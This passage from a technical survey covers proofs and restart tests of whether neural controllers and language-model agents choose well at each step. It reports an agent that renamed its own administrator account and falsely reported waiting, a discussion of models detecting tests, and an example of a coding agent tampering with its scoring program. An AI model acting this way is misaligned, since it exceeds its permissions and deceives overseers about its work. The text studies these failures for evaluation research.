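A tester also has to decide what counts as one state. A tester who can see which exit the driver has reached will find large gains from changing a single step of his optimal plan. Continuing at the first exit is worth 2 instead of 4/3, and exiting at the second is worth 4 instead of 2. These gains of 2/3 and 2 add up to 8/3, which is how much less the driver expects to get than someone who remembers and gets home every time. But he can't do better without a memory. Checking full histories therefore certifies any policy that passes, but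 even the best forgetful policy may fail. The best policy does pass if the tester checks only what the agent can distinguish, but a much worse one may pass too.

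## Proving one-step conditions for neural controllers

The state of a pendulum or a drone varies continuously, so nobody can check its controller one state at a time. A proof can still cover every state if each calculation covers a whole region. For the sequential auctions, checking the corners of each region was enough because the best achievable profit was convex. A neural network's output is generally not convex in its input, so researchers have to bound it in other ways.

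### One decision of one network

Suppose an obstacle is directly ahead of a robot. A noisy sensor gives a reading *x*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The robot's network computes a score for turning and a score for driving forward, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. We want to prove that it turns for every possible reading.

Suppose the network has two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x - 0.2)$. These are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. The score for turning is $h_1 + 0.1$, and the score for driving forward is $h_2$.

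The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.8, so turning leads by at least 0 + 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The true lead is never below 0.1, but this bound is inconclusive because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which occurs at *x* = 0, with the highest $h_2$, which occurs at *x* = 1.

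Splitting the range of readings into quarters solves the problem. Between 0.25 and 0.5, $h_1$ is at least 0.25 and $h_2$ is at most 0.3, so turning leads by at least 0.05. Each of the other three quarters gives the same bound. Four calculations therefore prove the property for infinitely many readings. But a network with ten inputs, each split into four, would need about a million calculations.

An exact method considers two cases for each ReLU: its output is zero or positive. Once we fix a case for every unit, the network is linear and easy to check, but *n* units have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of cases. The general problem is NP-hard. Verifiers that use loose bounds are faster and never certify a false property, but they sometimes give no answer.

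*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares current tools on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and on small control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. As the number of properties to check grew, tools that propagate bounds consistently outperformed exact solvers. The best of these bound each unit by linear functions of the input instead of constants. Linear bounds would help in the robot example, where both hidden units increase with *x*.

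Some tools map the whole region of states where a policy takes an unsafe action, which is more useful for repairing the policy than a yes-or-no answer, but harder. On one aircraft task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. A method with sound approximations found 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds, and a probabilistic one found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

Other probabilistic methods bound the chance that a policy chooses an unsafe action when its input is uncertain. Such a bound may be enough for sensor noise, but it is weak evidence of sequential rationality, which must hold in every state, even rare ones such as the last in the *n*-choice task.

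All these methods check a single action against a hand-written rule, such as "turn if there is an obstacle ahead". They do not check whether following the rule leads to good outcomes. A controller can also pass the check at every step and still fail later, because small errors accumulate.

### Chaining steps

The direct way to verify several steps is to unroll them, giving the verifier one copy of the network for each step and constraints on how each action changes the next input. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool that combines network verification with this kind of bounded search, and applies it to learned policies that control Internet congestion, choose the quality of streamed video and schedule jobs on computer clusters.

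One natural requirement is that a congestion controller should not keep its sending rate low for long when network conditions are excellent. Given such a requirement, whiRL either proves that no violation exists within the chosen number of steps or returns a concrete scenario in which the policy violates it. Eliyahu and colleagues report that some of their requirements held, while others, equally basic, did not.

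Unrolling takes a lot of computation. Ten copies of a 100-unit network have 1,000 units, so the worst case grows from 2<sup>100</sup> combinations to 2<sup>1000</sup>. Eliyahu and colleagues could attempt it because policies for computer systems tend to be small. Experts choose a few informative inputs, such as recent delays and packet losses, so the network does not have to extract them from raw data. Many of these inputs are sliding windows over recent measurements, so successive inputs overlap and the verifier has fewer possibilities to search.

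A proof by induction can cover every step a controller takes, whereas a proof for ten steps does not cover the eleventh. The induction requires finding a set of states that the controller never leaves. Suppose a lane-keeping controller halves the car's distance from the centre of the lane every second, and the wind then moves the car by at most 0.1 metres. If the car is within 1 metre of the centre now, it will be within 0.6 metres a second later. Checking this one step is enough to prove that a car that starts within 1 metre stays within 1 metre forever.

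A failed induction check doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe, because the step that leaves the set may start from a state the controller never reaches. One can then try a smaller set, or assume that the last several states, not just the last one, were in the set.

If gusts can be arbitrarily strong, every set of this kind has some chance of failing, so we can prove at most that failure is unlikely.

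### A certificate for noisy systems

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for such systems, the reach-avoid supermartingale. It proves that, from every starting state, the controller reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe one, with probability at least *p*. The certificate is a continuous function *V* that assigns each state a number of at least 0 and satisfies three conditions:

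- *V* is at most 1 at every starting state.
- *V* is at least 1/(1 − *p*) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the target where *V* is below 1/(1 − *p*), one step under the policy lowers *V* by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average.

For *p* = 0.95, *V* must be at least 20 in unsafe states. We can think of *V* as the fortune of a gambler who starts with at most 1, never goes into debt and loses money on average in every round. Suppose he stops if he reaches 20. If the chance of that were more than 1/20, his average final fortune would be more than 1, which is impossible in a losing game. The system therefore enters the unsafe region with probability at most 1/20.

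*V* also falls by at least ε per step on average and cannot go below 0, so the average number of steps before the system reaches the target or *V* reaches 20 is at most 1/ε. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 95%. The certificate takes its name from "supermartingale", the term in probability theory for a process that never rises on average.

Here is a small example. A robot moves along squares numbered 0 to 6, where square 0 is the target and square 6 is a stairwell. It starts on square 1. At each step it moves one square towards the target with probability 3/4 and one square away with probability 1/4. Let $V(k) = 2^{k-1}$, which is 1 at the start and 32 at the stairwell. The average value of *V* after a step is

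$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12 V(k) + \tfrac14\cdot 2V(k) = 0.875\,V(k),$$

so *V* falls by an eighth, which is never less than 0.125. The robot therefore falls down the stairs with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%.

The exact probability is 2/728, or about 0.3%, so the certificate is correct but loose. It covers runs of any length, although we checked only five squares. As in the one-shot deviation principle, a condition on single steps at every relevant state establishes a property of whole runs. Because the condition is an inequality, many different functions satisfy it, and a neural network only has to learn one of them.

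### Learning the function and checking it

Žikelić and colleagues use one neural network for the policy and another for *V*, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. They first train the policy with PPO, using a reward of 1 in the target region and −1 in the unsafe region. A learner and a verifier then take turns. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a stored set of states, and the verifier tries to prove that no violations remain anywhere.

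For the first two conditions, the verifier divides the state space into a grid and computes interval bounds on *V* over each relevant cell. The third condition is harder to check because there is no formula for the average of a neural network's output over random noise. The verifier divides the range of possible noise values into cells, finds an upper bound on *V* for each cell, and averages these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities.

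It does this only at the grid points, and covers the states in between using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let $L_V$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ be the constants of *V*, the policy and the environment's dynamics. Moving a distance τ from a grid point changes *V* by at most $L_V\tau$. It changes the action by at most $L_\pi\tau$, the next state by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, and the average next value of *V* by at most $L_V L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The verifier therefore requires *V* to fall at each grid point by more than

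$$\tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big).$$

If $L_V = 10$, $L_\pi = 2$ and $L_f = 1$, then *K* = 40. With a grid fine enough that τ = 0.001, *V* must fall by more than 0.04 on average at each grid point. This guarantees that *V* also falls on average at every state in between.

If the check fails, the verifier adds the violating points to the learner's stored states and refines the grid, and the learner trains again. The learner also penalises large Lipschitz constants because they require finer grids. The loop ends when the verifier finds a proof or time runs out. If time runs out, the policy may or may not be safe.

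The learner estimates averages from samples, but this does not weaken the proof because the verifier uses only bounds, unlike the verifier for the sequential auctions.

### What has been certified

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three tasks whose states have only two dimensions, with a three-hour time limit. The highest probabilities they certified were between 90% and 94%. These are lower bounds, so the controllers may have been considerably safer.

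They also tried to certify fixed policies that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training, but all three attempts ran out of time. When the learner could also change the policy, they certified 96.7% for one task and 80.9% for another, but certification still failed for the pendulum. The experiment shows that the method's success depends partly on changing the policy to make it easier to certify. It doesn't show how often the method would fail for a good fixed policy, because the briefly trained policies may have been unsafe.

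High probabilities are hard to certify because they require *V* to be very steep. In the pendulum task, the starting region is 0.3 away from the unsafe region. To certify 95%, *V* must rise from at most 1 to at least 20 over that distance, so $L_V$ is at least 63. To certify 99.9999%, *V* must rise to a million, so $L_V$ is over three million and the grid would have to be extremely fine.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, solve this by training a network to represent the logarithm of *V*. The logarithm needs to rise only from 0 to 13.8 to certify 99.9999%, so its Lipschitz constant can be as low as 46 in the pendulum task. The third condition becomes

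$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{W(s')}\big] \le W(s) - \varepsilon,$$

where *W* is the logarithm of *V* and *s*′ is the next state. This is somewhat harder to satisfy than an ordinary average decrease in *W*, but the gain from the smaller slope is much greater. In one of their examples, the logarithmic condition allows a grid over 60 times coarser in each dimension, which in two dimensions means at least 3,600 times fewer points.

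Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual bound multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input, which is too pessimistic if the directions that one layer stretches most matter little to the next. They instead weight each unit by its effect on later layers, and use the fact that a ReLU is the average of the identity function and another function that never stretches distances. For a small example network, the two improvements together reduce the bound from 10 to 4. Their verifier refines the grid only where a check fails, and only if no grid point violates the conditions outright, since a finer grid couldn't fix such a violation.

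The table compares the highest certified probabilities. Badings and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per run. The times are averages over ten runs and exclude the policy's initial training.

| Task | State dimensions | Žikelić and colleagues | Badings and colleagues | Average time, Badings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 93.3% | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | – | 99.9999% | 175 s |
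| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | – | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | – | 99.99% | 400 s |

When Badings and colleagues ran their own version of the older method on the same machine, it took 721 seconds to certify 80% for the pendulum and could not reliably certify 90%, so the improvement is not due to faster hardware. In a preliminary test with a four-dimensional state, the new method certified up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs.

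They also started from policies trained by four other reinforcement-learning algorithms. The method certified most of these at 99.9999%, though no single choice of training settings worked for every task. Here too the learner kept changing the policy, so the certificate applies to the final policy, not the one the algorithm originally produced.

### From safety to optimality

A controller can reach its target safely with probability 99.9999% and still take ten times as long as necessary. To certify that a policy is nearly optimal, we need a bound on the reward the best policy could achieve, which a similar one-step condition provides.

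Suppose a bounded function *U* satisfies

$$U(s) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')] \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a,$$

where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward and the discount factor γ is below 1. Then *U* is at least the optimal value at every state. To see this, take any plan and apply the inequality at its first step, then at its second, and so on. After *n* steps, $U(s_0)$ is at least the plan's expected discounted reward so far plus $\gamma^n$ times the expected value of *U* at the state it has reached. The last term shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so no plan can earn more than $U(s_0)$.

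For a lower bound, we reverse the inequality and consider only the action that the policy takes. If a bounded function *L* satisfies

$$L(s) \;\le\; r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(s')] \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

the same argument shows that the policy's value is at least *L*. The policy's loss at any state is therefore at most *U* − *L* there.

In the delivery robot example, let *U* be 3.1 at the junction and 2.8 at the depot. At the junction, 3.1 exceeds both possible rewards, 3 and 1. At the depot, 2.8 exceeds the 2 from the short job and the 0.9 × 3.1 = 2.79 from driving out. So *U* is valid for every policy. For the policy "drive out; left", let *L* be 2.9 at the junction and 2.6 at the depot, which is valid because 2.9 is below 3 and 2.6 is below 0.9 × 2.9 = 2.61. The loss is therefore at most *U* − *L* = 0.2 at both states. The actual loss is zero, but we can prove this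 bound without knowing the exact values.

For the policy "short job; right", any valid *L* is at most 1 at the junction. The gap there is at least 2 for any valid *U*, so the policy fails even though it never visits the junction.

The earlier bound on total loss is a special case. If a policy's one-step gain is at most ε everywhere, then its exact value is a valid *L*, and adding ε/(1 − γ) to that value gives a valid *U*. In the general version, *U* and *L* can be any functions that pass the check, including neural networks, so nobody has to estimate the policy's value and hope the error is small. *U* can also be closer to the optimal value in some states than in others.

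The verification methods for supermartingales would apply to *U* and *L* with few changes. But *U* needs a check for every action, whereas a safety certificate needs one only for the policy's own action. For a pendulum with two state variables and one continuous action, this adds a third dimension to the grid. With 1,000 points per dimension, the number of checks rises from a million to a billion.

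As with one-step gains, small errors matter more when the horizon is long. If the inequality for *U* may fail by up to *e*, we can repair it by adding *e*/(1 − γ) to *U* everywhere.

Neither Žikelić and colleagues nor Badings and colleagues verify such a pair of functions for a general reward. Marzari and colleagues survey safety, robustness and reachability, but not optimality.

For one objective, however, the existing certificates already bound the loss. Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching the target safely and 0 otherwise, without discounting. A policy's value is then its probability of success, which cannot exceed 1, so *U* = 1 is valid. A certificate of at least 99.9999% success therefore proves that, from every starting state, no other policy could improve the chance of success by more than one in a million.

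This guarantee weakens away from the starting states. By the gambling argument, a state with *V*(*s*) = *v* has a failure probability of at most (1 − *p*)*v*. With *p* = 0.95, the possible loss is 5 percentage points where *V* = 1 and 50 where *V* = 10. Where *V* is 20 or more, the certificate guarantees nothing. Some of these states may be hopeless for any policy, for example because a crash is already unavoidable, while a better policy could succeed from others. The bound *U* = 1 does not distinguish between the two. Certifying sequential rationality there requires a more accurate *U* that is low where every policy fails.

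### Dimension

The number of grid points, like the number of cells in the auctions, multiplies with every added dimension. The simulated robot HalfCheetah gives its policy 17 numbers, so a grid with 200 points per dimension would have about 10<sup>39</sup> points. Refining the grid only where necessary helps a great deal but doesn't remove the exponential growth. Badings and colleagues note that, among the alternatives, logical solvers cope badly with large networks, and methods that repeatedly split the state space also cope badly with many dimensions.

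When a policy has memory, a verifier must account for the policy's internal state as well as the environment's state. Marzari and colleagues point out that the verifier usually has to include internal states that no real sequence of observations could produce. It may then report a failure that could never happen, because the failure depends on one of those states. Restricting the check to internal states that can occur is computationally intractable in general.

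Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are even harder to verify because their attention mechanism, unlike a ReLU network, is not piecewise linear, and their input is a history of varying length. Marzari and colleagues list them as an open problem.

### The model of the environment

The supermartingale proof uses the environment's dynamics, their Lipschitz constant and the probability distribution of the noise, and it holds for the real system only if all three are correct. Verification therefore requires equations for the environment, even though the reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the policy from experience alone.

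A certificate can tolerate a small error in the model. If the real next state is always within η of the predicted one, the average next value of *V* is at most $L_V\eta$ higher than predicted. The certificate remains valid as long as $L_V\eta$ is less than the guaranteed fall ε. For the pendulum at 95%, where $L_V$ is at least 63, a fall of 0.01 per step allows a model error of at most 0.00016. So the steepness of *V* that makes high probabilities hard to certify also makes an ordinary certificate sensitive to model error. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to changes in the dynamics to future work.

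The methods also assume that the next state changes smoothly with the current state and action, which is false for many mechanical tasks. For example, a tiny change in the height of a walking robot's foot can determine whether it clears a step or catches on it.

Even the division of time into steps is part of the model. A physical system moves continuously, so it can pass through an unsafe region between two steps, and it may also behave differently from its step-by-step version. If a discrete model halves a deviation at each step, 50% remains after one step. If the real system instead corrects the deviation continuously at a rate of one half per step, about 61% remains after the same time.

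*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) therefore replaces the average fall per step with an average rate of change at each instant. The probability bound is unchanged. If *V* starts at no more than 1 and is at least 20 in unsafe states, then with probability at least 95% the system avoids those states until it reaches its target. The certificate can also bound the probability that the system remains in the target region afterwards. It still requires a correct equation for how the system moves and how noise affects it.

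The upper bound *U* requires the most accuracy from the model because it covers actions that the policy never takes. An engineer can compare the model's predictions with the real system while the controller runs, but this tests only the actions the controller takes. If the model underestimates what some untried action would achieve, *U* will be too low, and a policy may be certified as nearly optimal when a much better one exists.

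## Single-step checks of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that sends a language model instructions and a record of everything so far, carries out any tool call in the reply, such as a web search or a shell command, adds the result to the record and repeats. Proofs about neural controllers start from equations for the environment, but these agents work in environments such as mailboxes and software repositories, for which nobody has equations. Without equations, a tester can estimate an agent's one-step gains only by sampling.

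### What counts as a single action

A language-model agent's state consists of its history (the instructions, the model's earlier output and the tools' replies) and anything in the outside world that affects what happens next. If the program cuts off older text to save space, the agent forgets part of its history, and the one-shot deviation principle may no longer hold.

The action a tester changes may be a token (a word or part of a word), a step of reasoning or a whole tool call. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing an outcome back to single actions, cites a coding setup in which agents took about 64 turns per task and a reasoning model that wrote about 23,000 tokens per competition problem. To guarantee a total loss of at most 10 percentage points, every one-step gain would have to be below about 0.16 points for the coding agents, with turns as actions,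 and below about 0.0004 points for the reasoning model, with tokens as actions.

Checking an agent one token at a time can also hide mistakes. Suppose an agent is about to write a command to delete a folder that it should move. If the tester changes only the first token from "delete" to "move", the agent may complete the command with arguments that suit a deletion, and the command fails. A single-token change then improves the outcome only at an off-path state, the half-written "move" command, which never occurs in real runs. Replacing the whole tool call avoids this problem, but the number of possible calls is practically unlimited.

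### Restarting the agent

To estimate the gain from a different action, the tester repeatedly restarts the agent from a saved state, substitutes that action, and lets the same agent continue to the end. The tester also runs the agent repeatedly from the same state without the substitution. The difference between the two average outcomes estimates the advantage of the substituted action.

Zhang proves that a comparison of this kind is unbiased if both branches start from the same effective state, including any hidden part that affects the result, and share the same later policy, time limit and scoring. Old logs can't replace such a comparison. Suppose a customer-service agent sent a replacement when the item was in stock and gave a refund when it wasn't, but the log doesn't record stock. Half of the customers got each, and all were satisfied. Perhaps a refund would have satisfied everyone,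 while a replacement would have failed whenever the item was out of stock. Or perhaps the customers who got a replacement would have been unhappy with a refund, and the others would have liked either. The log would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which action is better, even on average.

The number of restarts depends on how small a gain the tester wants to detect. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time from the saved state, and a different tool call would raise this to 51%. With 1,000 continuations per action, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so noise would hide the gain. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the tester needs about

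$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times 0.50+0.51\times 0.49)}{0.01^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

continuations per action. If the success rates were 95% and 96%, about 6,700 would be enough, because outcomes vary less.

Trying four alternatives at each of 50 steps takes 200 comparisons. Even if no alternative made a difference, about ten comparisons would raise a false alarm. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% takes about 101,000 continuations per action, or 25 million for one run of the agent. Even then, a pass proves little, because small gains can go undetected. If 39,000 continuations per action show no difference, the true gain could still be about 0.6 points, and 50 such gains could add up to 30 points. The tester also tries only four alternatives per step, so the test is a search for failures and has the same weaknesses as the searches against Go programs.

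### Systems that cannot go back

For a mathematics problem, the text is nearly the whole state, so restarting is easy. Restarting is harder for an agent that has sent an email or paid a bill, because it has changed something outside its own record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that current frameworks for saving and restoring agents can let a restored agent make the same payment again. Ordinary software prevents this by recognising a repeated request, but a language model may write the request differently the second time, so the repeat may go unrecognised.

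They describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Instead of looking him up, the agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring only the agent's own record would leave the account renamed. If a tester restarted such an agent a thousand times on a live system, later continuations would start with the changes made by earlier ones. People who had already answered one message would also respond differently to the next.

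Testers therefore mostly use copies they can reset completely, such as a software repository in an isolated container. The measured gains apply to the real system only if the copy behaves like it.

### How well learned values rank the next step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used restarts to train language models on mathematics problems. At each step of a solution, they fed the text so far back to the model, generated nine continuations and took the share that reached the right answer as the value of that state. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine after it, the step's estimated advantage is 5/9. When the true value is one half, a single estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 24. Errors of this size are tolerable in training, which averages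 over many steps, but too large for judging a single step.

These estimates replaced PPO's value network, which predicts a state's value without generating continuations. Training with restarts reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and in two thirds of the time for one with 7 billion.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested how well the value network could rank alternative steps, as a single-step check requires. They sampled five possible next steps from the same state, estimated each one's value from 256 continuations and checked whether the network gave the best step the highest value. For most of training, the network did little better than chance (20%). Estimates from restarts identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training.

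The reference values are uncertain by up to about 3 points, so when several steps are nearly equal, which one counts as best is partly chance. But both methods were compared against the same values, so this cannot explain why only the network failed. The network's predictions explained 70–90% of the variance in outcomes, so it was not badly trained by the usual measure. It probably failed anyway because most of this variance is between easy and hard problems. A network can learn to distinguish those and still be almost unable to tell which of two next steps is better.

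Restart estimates also fell within 5 points of the reference value 70–90% of the time, while the network's did so at most 65% of the time. With nine restarts, however, no estimate can fall within 5 points of a true value of 50%, because the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9. The high figure must therefore come mainly from states where success or failure was nearly settled, and nine restarts are a poor guide to finely balanced decisions.

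Some later work tries to repair the value network instead. *TPPO* (2026), for example, aims to improve how it learns without generating extra continuations.

### Restoring the model's own state

VinePPO assumes that feeding a model's text back to it restores the state it was in when it wrote that text. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested this assumption on three small models. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers slightly affects the result, and that order depends on how the software groups requests. A model rereading a text can therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the next token than it did while writing.

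Matteson looked at tokens where the model's first and second choices were close, and used restarts to estimate how much the choice affected the final answer. In the main experiment, with four continuations per choice, repeat measurements disagreed with the original about whether the effect was positive, negative or zero in 15% of cases when he restarted from the saved internal state, and in 34% when he fed the text back. Most disagreements were between zero and a small effect, and they showed no clear bias over many tokens. They matter mainly for identifying particular tokens as decisive. Software that always adds numbers in the same order eliminated both kinds of disagreement.

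### Restarting agents that use tools

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies restarts to an agent that fixes software bugs. It calls a test environment *forkable* if a restored copy responds to any later sequence of actions with the same probabilities as the original. To approximate this property, Li, Wang and colleagues trained only on 3,472 tasks that gave consistent results over three reruns.

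The training method restores the files and the conversation at up to four chosen steps in a run, samples a different tool call at each, and lets the agent finish once. The credit for the original call is the result of the original run minus the result of the new one. On average, this equals the value of the original call minus the average value of the sampled alternatives. The one-step gain instead compares the agent's choice with the best alternative.

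The method raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software faults, to 41.7%. GRPO, a common method that gives every action in a run the same credit, reached 36.7% in the same training time. This is good evidence that restarts provide useful information about single tool calls. However, each comparison is weak evidence about a particular call because it uses only one pair of runs. If both calls succeed 40% of the time, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 69 percentage points.

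The choice of steps would also be wrong for a certificate, because it leaves out mistakes the agent made confidently. Li and colleagues restart only where the agent was uncertain, which is sensible for training, since an agent that is nearly sure of one action gives no plausible alternative to sample. *CIPO* (2026) restricts the alternatives differently. It replaces a ready-made sequence of tool calls with its first call, or a single call with a whole sequence, and lets the same agent finish.

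### Errors that stay in the record

A check that takes less work would grade each step separately, starting from a correct history. Even if this measured the per-step success rate accurately, the chance of a failure would still grow with the length of the run. An agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

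Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless run falls to *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the answer is about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of *s* = 50%, the longest feasible task is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Improving per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible task ten times longer, but a restart test would need thousands of continuations to detect that improvement.

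They then tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed common words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15.

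To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after a correct history but became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue error-filled text with more errors.

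Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterwards. Its chance of a flawless 100-step run is 37%, the same as if its error rate had stayed at 1%, because that chance depends only on its accuracy after correct histories. But it makes about 2.5 errors per run on average, compared with 1 at the constant rate. A test that starts only from correct histories cannot detect this difference, because it never measures accuracy after a mistake. The restart test can detect it, because the value of avoiding an early mistake includes avoiding the later mistakes that would have followed.

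Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not show self-conditioning. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their training, or because the program removed their earlier reasoning from the record. Most current agents also reason this way, so self-conditioning may be much weaker in them. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20–48% looked like self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in such tasks are correct.

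An early error can ruin a run without causing any new ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong filter or a mistaken diagnosis stays in the agent's working material and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes from failed runs and concluded that the main danger is that agents rarely correct their first mistake. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. All these runs failed, so they don't show how often agents notice and repair their mistakes in successful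 runs.

The length of the record alone may also matter. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites research on web agents whose success rates fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history.

### Agents that play each other repeatedly

Some theoretical work tries to prove results about language-model agents without measuring gains. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) considers agents that play the same game with each other forever and see all past actions. Because language models sample their output, Kang assumes that each agent draws one guess about its opponents' strategies from its beliefs and plays a best response to that guess, rather than to its beliefs as a whole.

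If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this loses at most the probability that two independent guesses would differ. An agent that assigns 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another loses at most 1 − (0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup>) = 0.18, and one that assigns 99% and 1% loses at most about 0.02. As the agents learn about each other, the loss shrinks towards zero, and Kang proves that their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

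The proof assumes that each agent guesses its opponents' strategies from a finite menu that contains the true ones, and that play eventually reveals those strategies or ones that are equivalent for the proof's purposes. An agent facing an unfamiliar program cannot know that its menu contains the right strategy. The proof also excludes some games in which the players' interests conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors. In the experiments, Qwen 3.5-27B guessed the opponent's strategy from a short menu, and the procedure around it simulated several replies and chose the best. The results therefore support the procedure as a whole more than the model alone.

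Kang's theorem covers only the histories that occur in play, so the equilibrium may depend on empty threats and fail a single-step check at other histories.

In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) treat the companies that provide the models as the players. Each provider advises many clients, who are matched at random, and wants the best total outcome for its own clients. For repeated play, they prove that any feasible outcome can be an approximate Nash equilibrium if it gives each provider more than that provider could guarantee itself alone. They don't prove that these equilibria are subgame perfect.

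Their one-round example shows that a single-step check can mislead by changing one client's action when the provider chooses a policy for all its clients. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −2 and mutual defection −4, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player −5. One provider advises 90% of clients, and a smaller one advises the rest. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its own to defect. A cooperating client gets −2.3 on average and would get −0.4 by defecting, so a tester who changes one client's action finds a gain of 1.9. But if the large provider told all its clients to defect, they would get −4. Its policy is a best response for the provider, even though each of its clients would gain by defecting alone.

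None of these papers certifies that a language-model agent is sequentially rational. The restart experiments estimate some differences at some histories, and the theorems about repeated games establish a weaker kind of equilibrium.

### States that look like tests

Another difficulty is that an agent restarted from an edited history may act differently than it would without signs that the situation is artificial, because the history is the agent's state and any such signs are part of it. A substituted tool call that the model would never have written could be one of these signs.

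Language models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them directly which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats. Newer models may be better at this. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or change its behaviour because of it.

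### The reward that the tester writes down

Every one-step gain also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

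The choice of reward can reverse the result of a single-step check, even when the saved state and the continuations are identical. Suppose a coding agent can fix a fault honestly, which works 60% of the time, or alter the program that scores its work, which produces a passing score 95% of the time. If the reward is the score, an agent that always works honestly fails the check because it could gain 35 percentage points by cheating at this step. If cheating counts as failure, the honest agent passes this comparison, and an agent that cheats could gain 60 points by working honestly.
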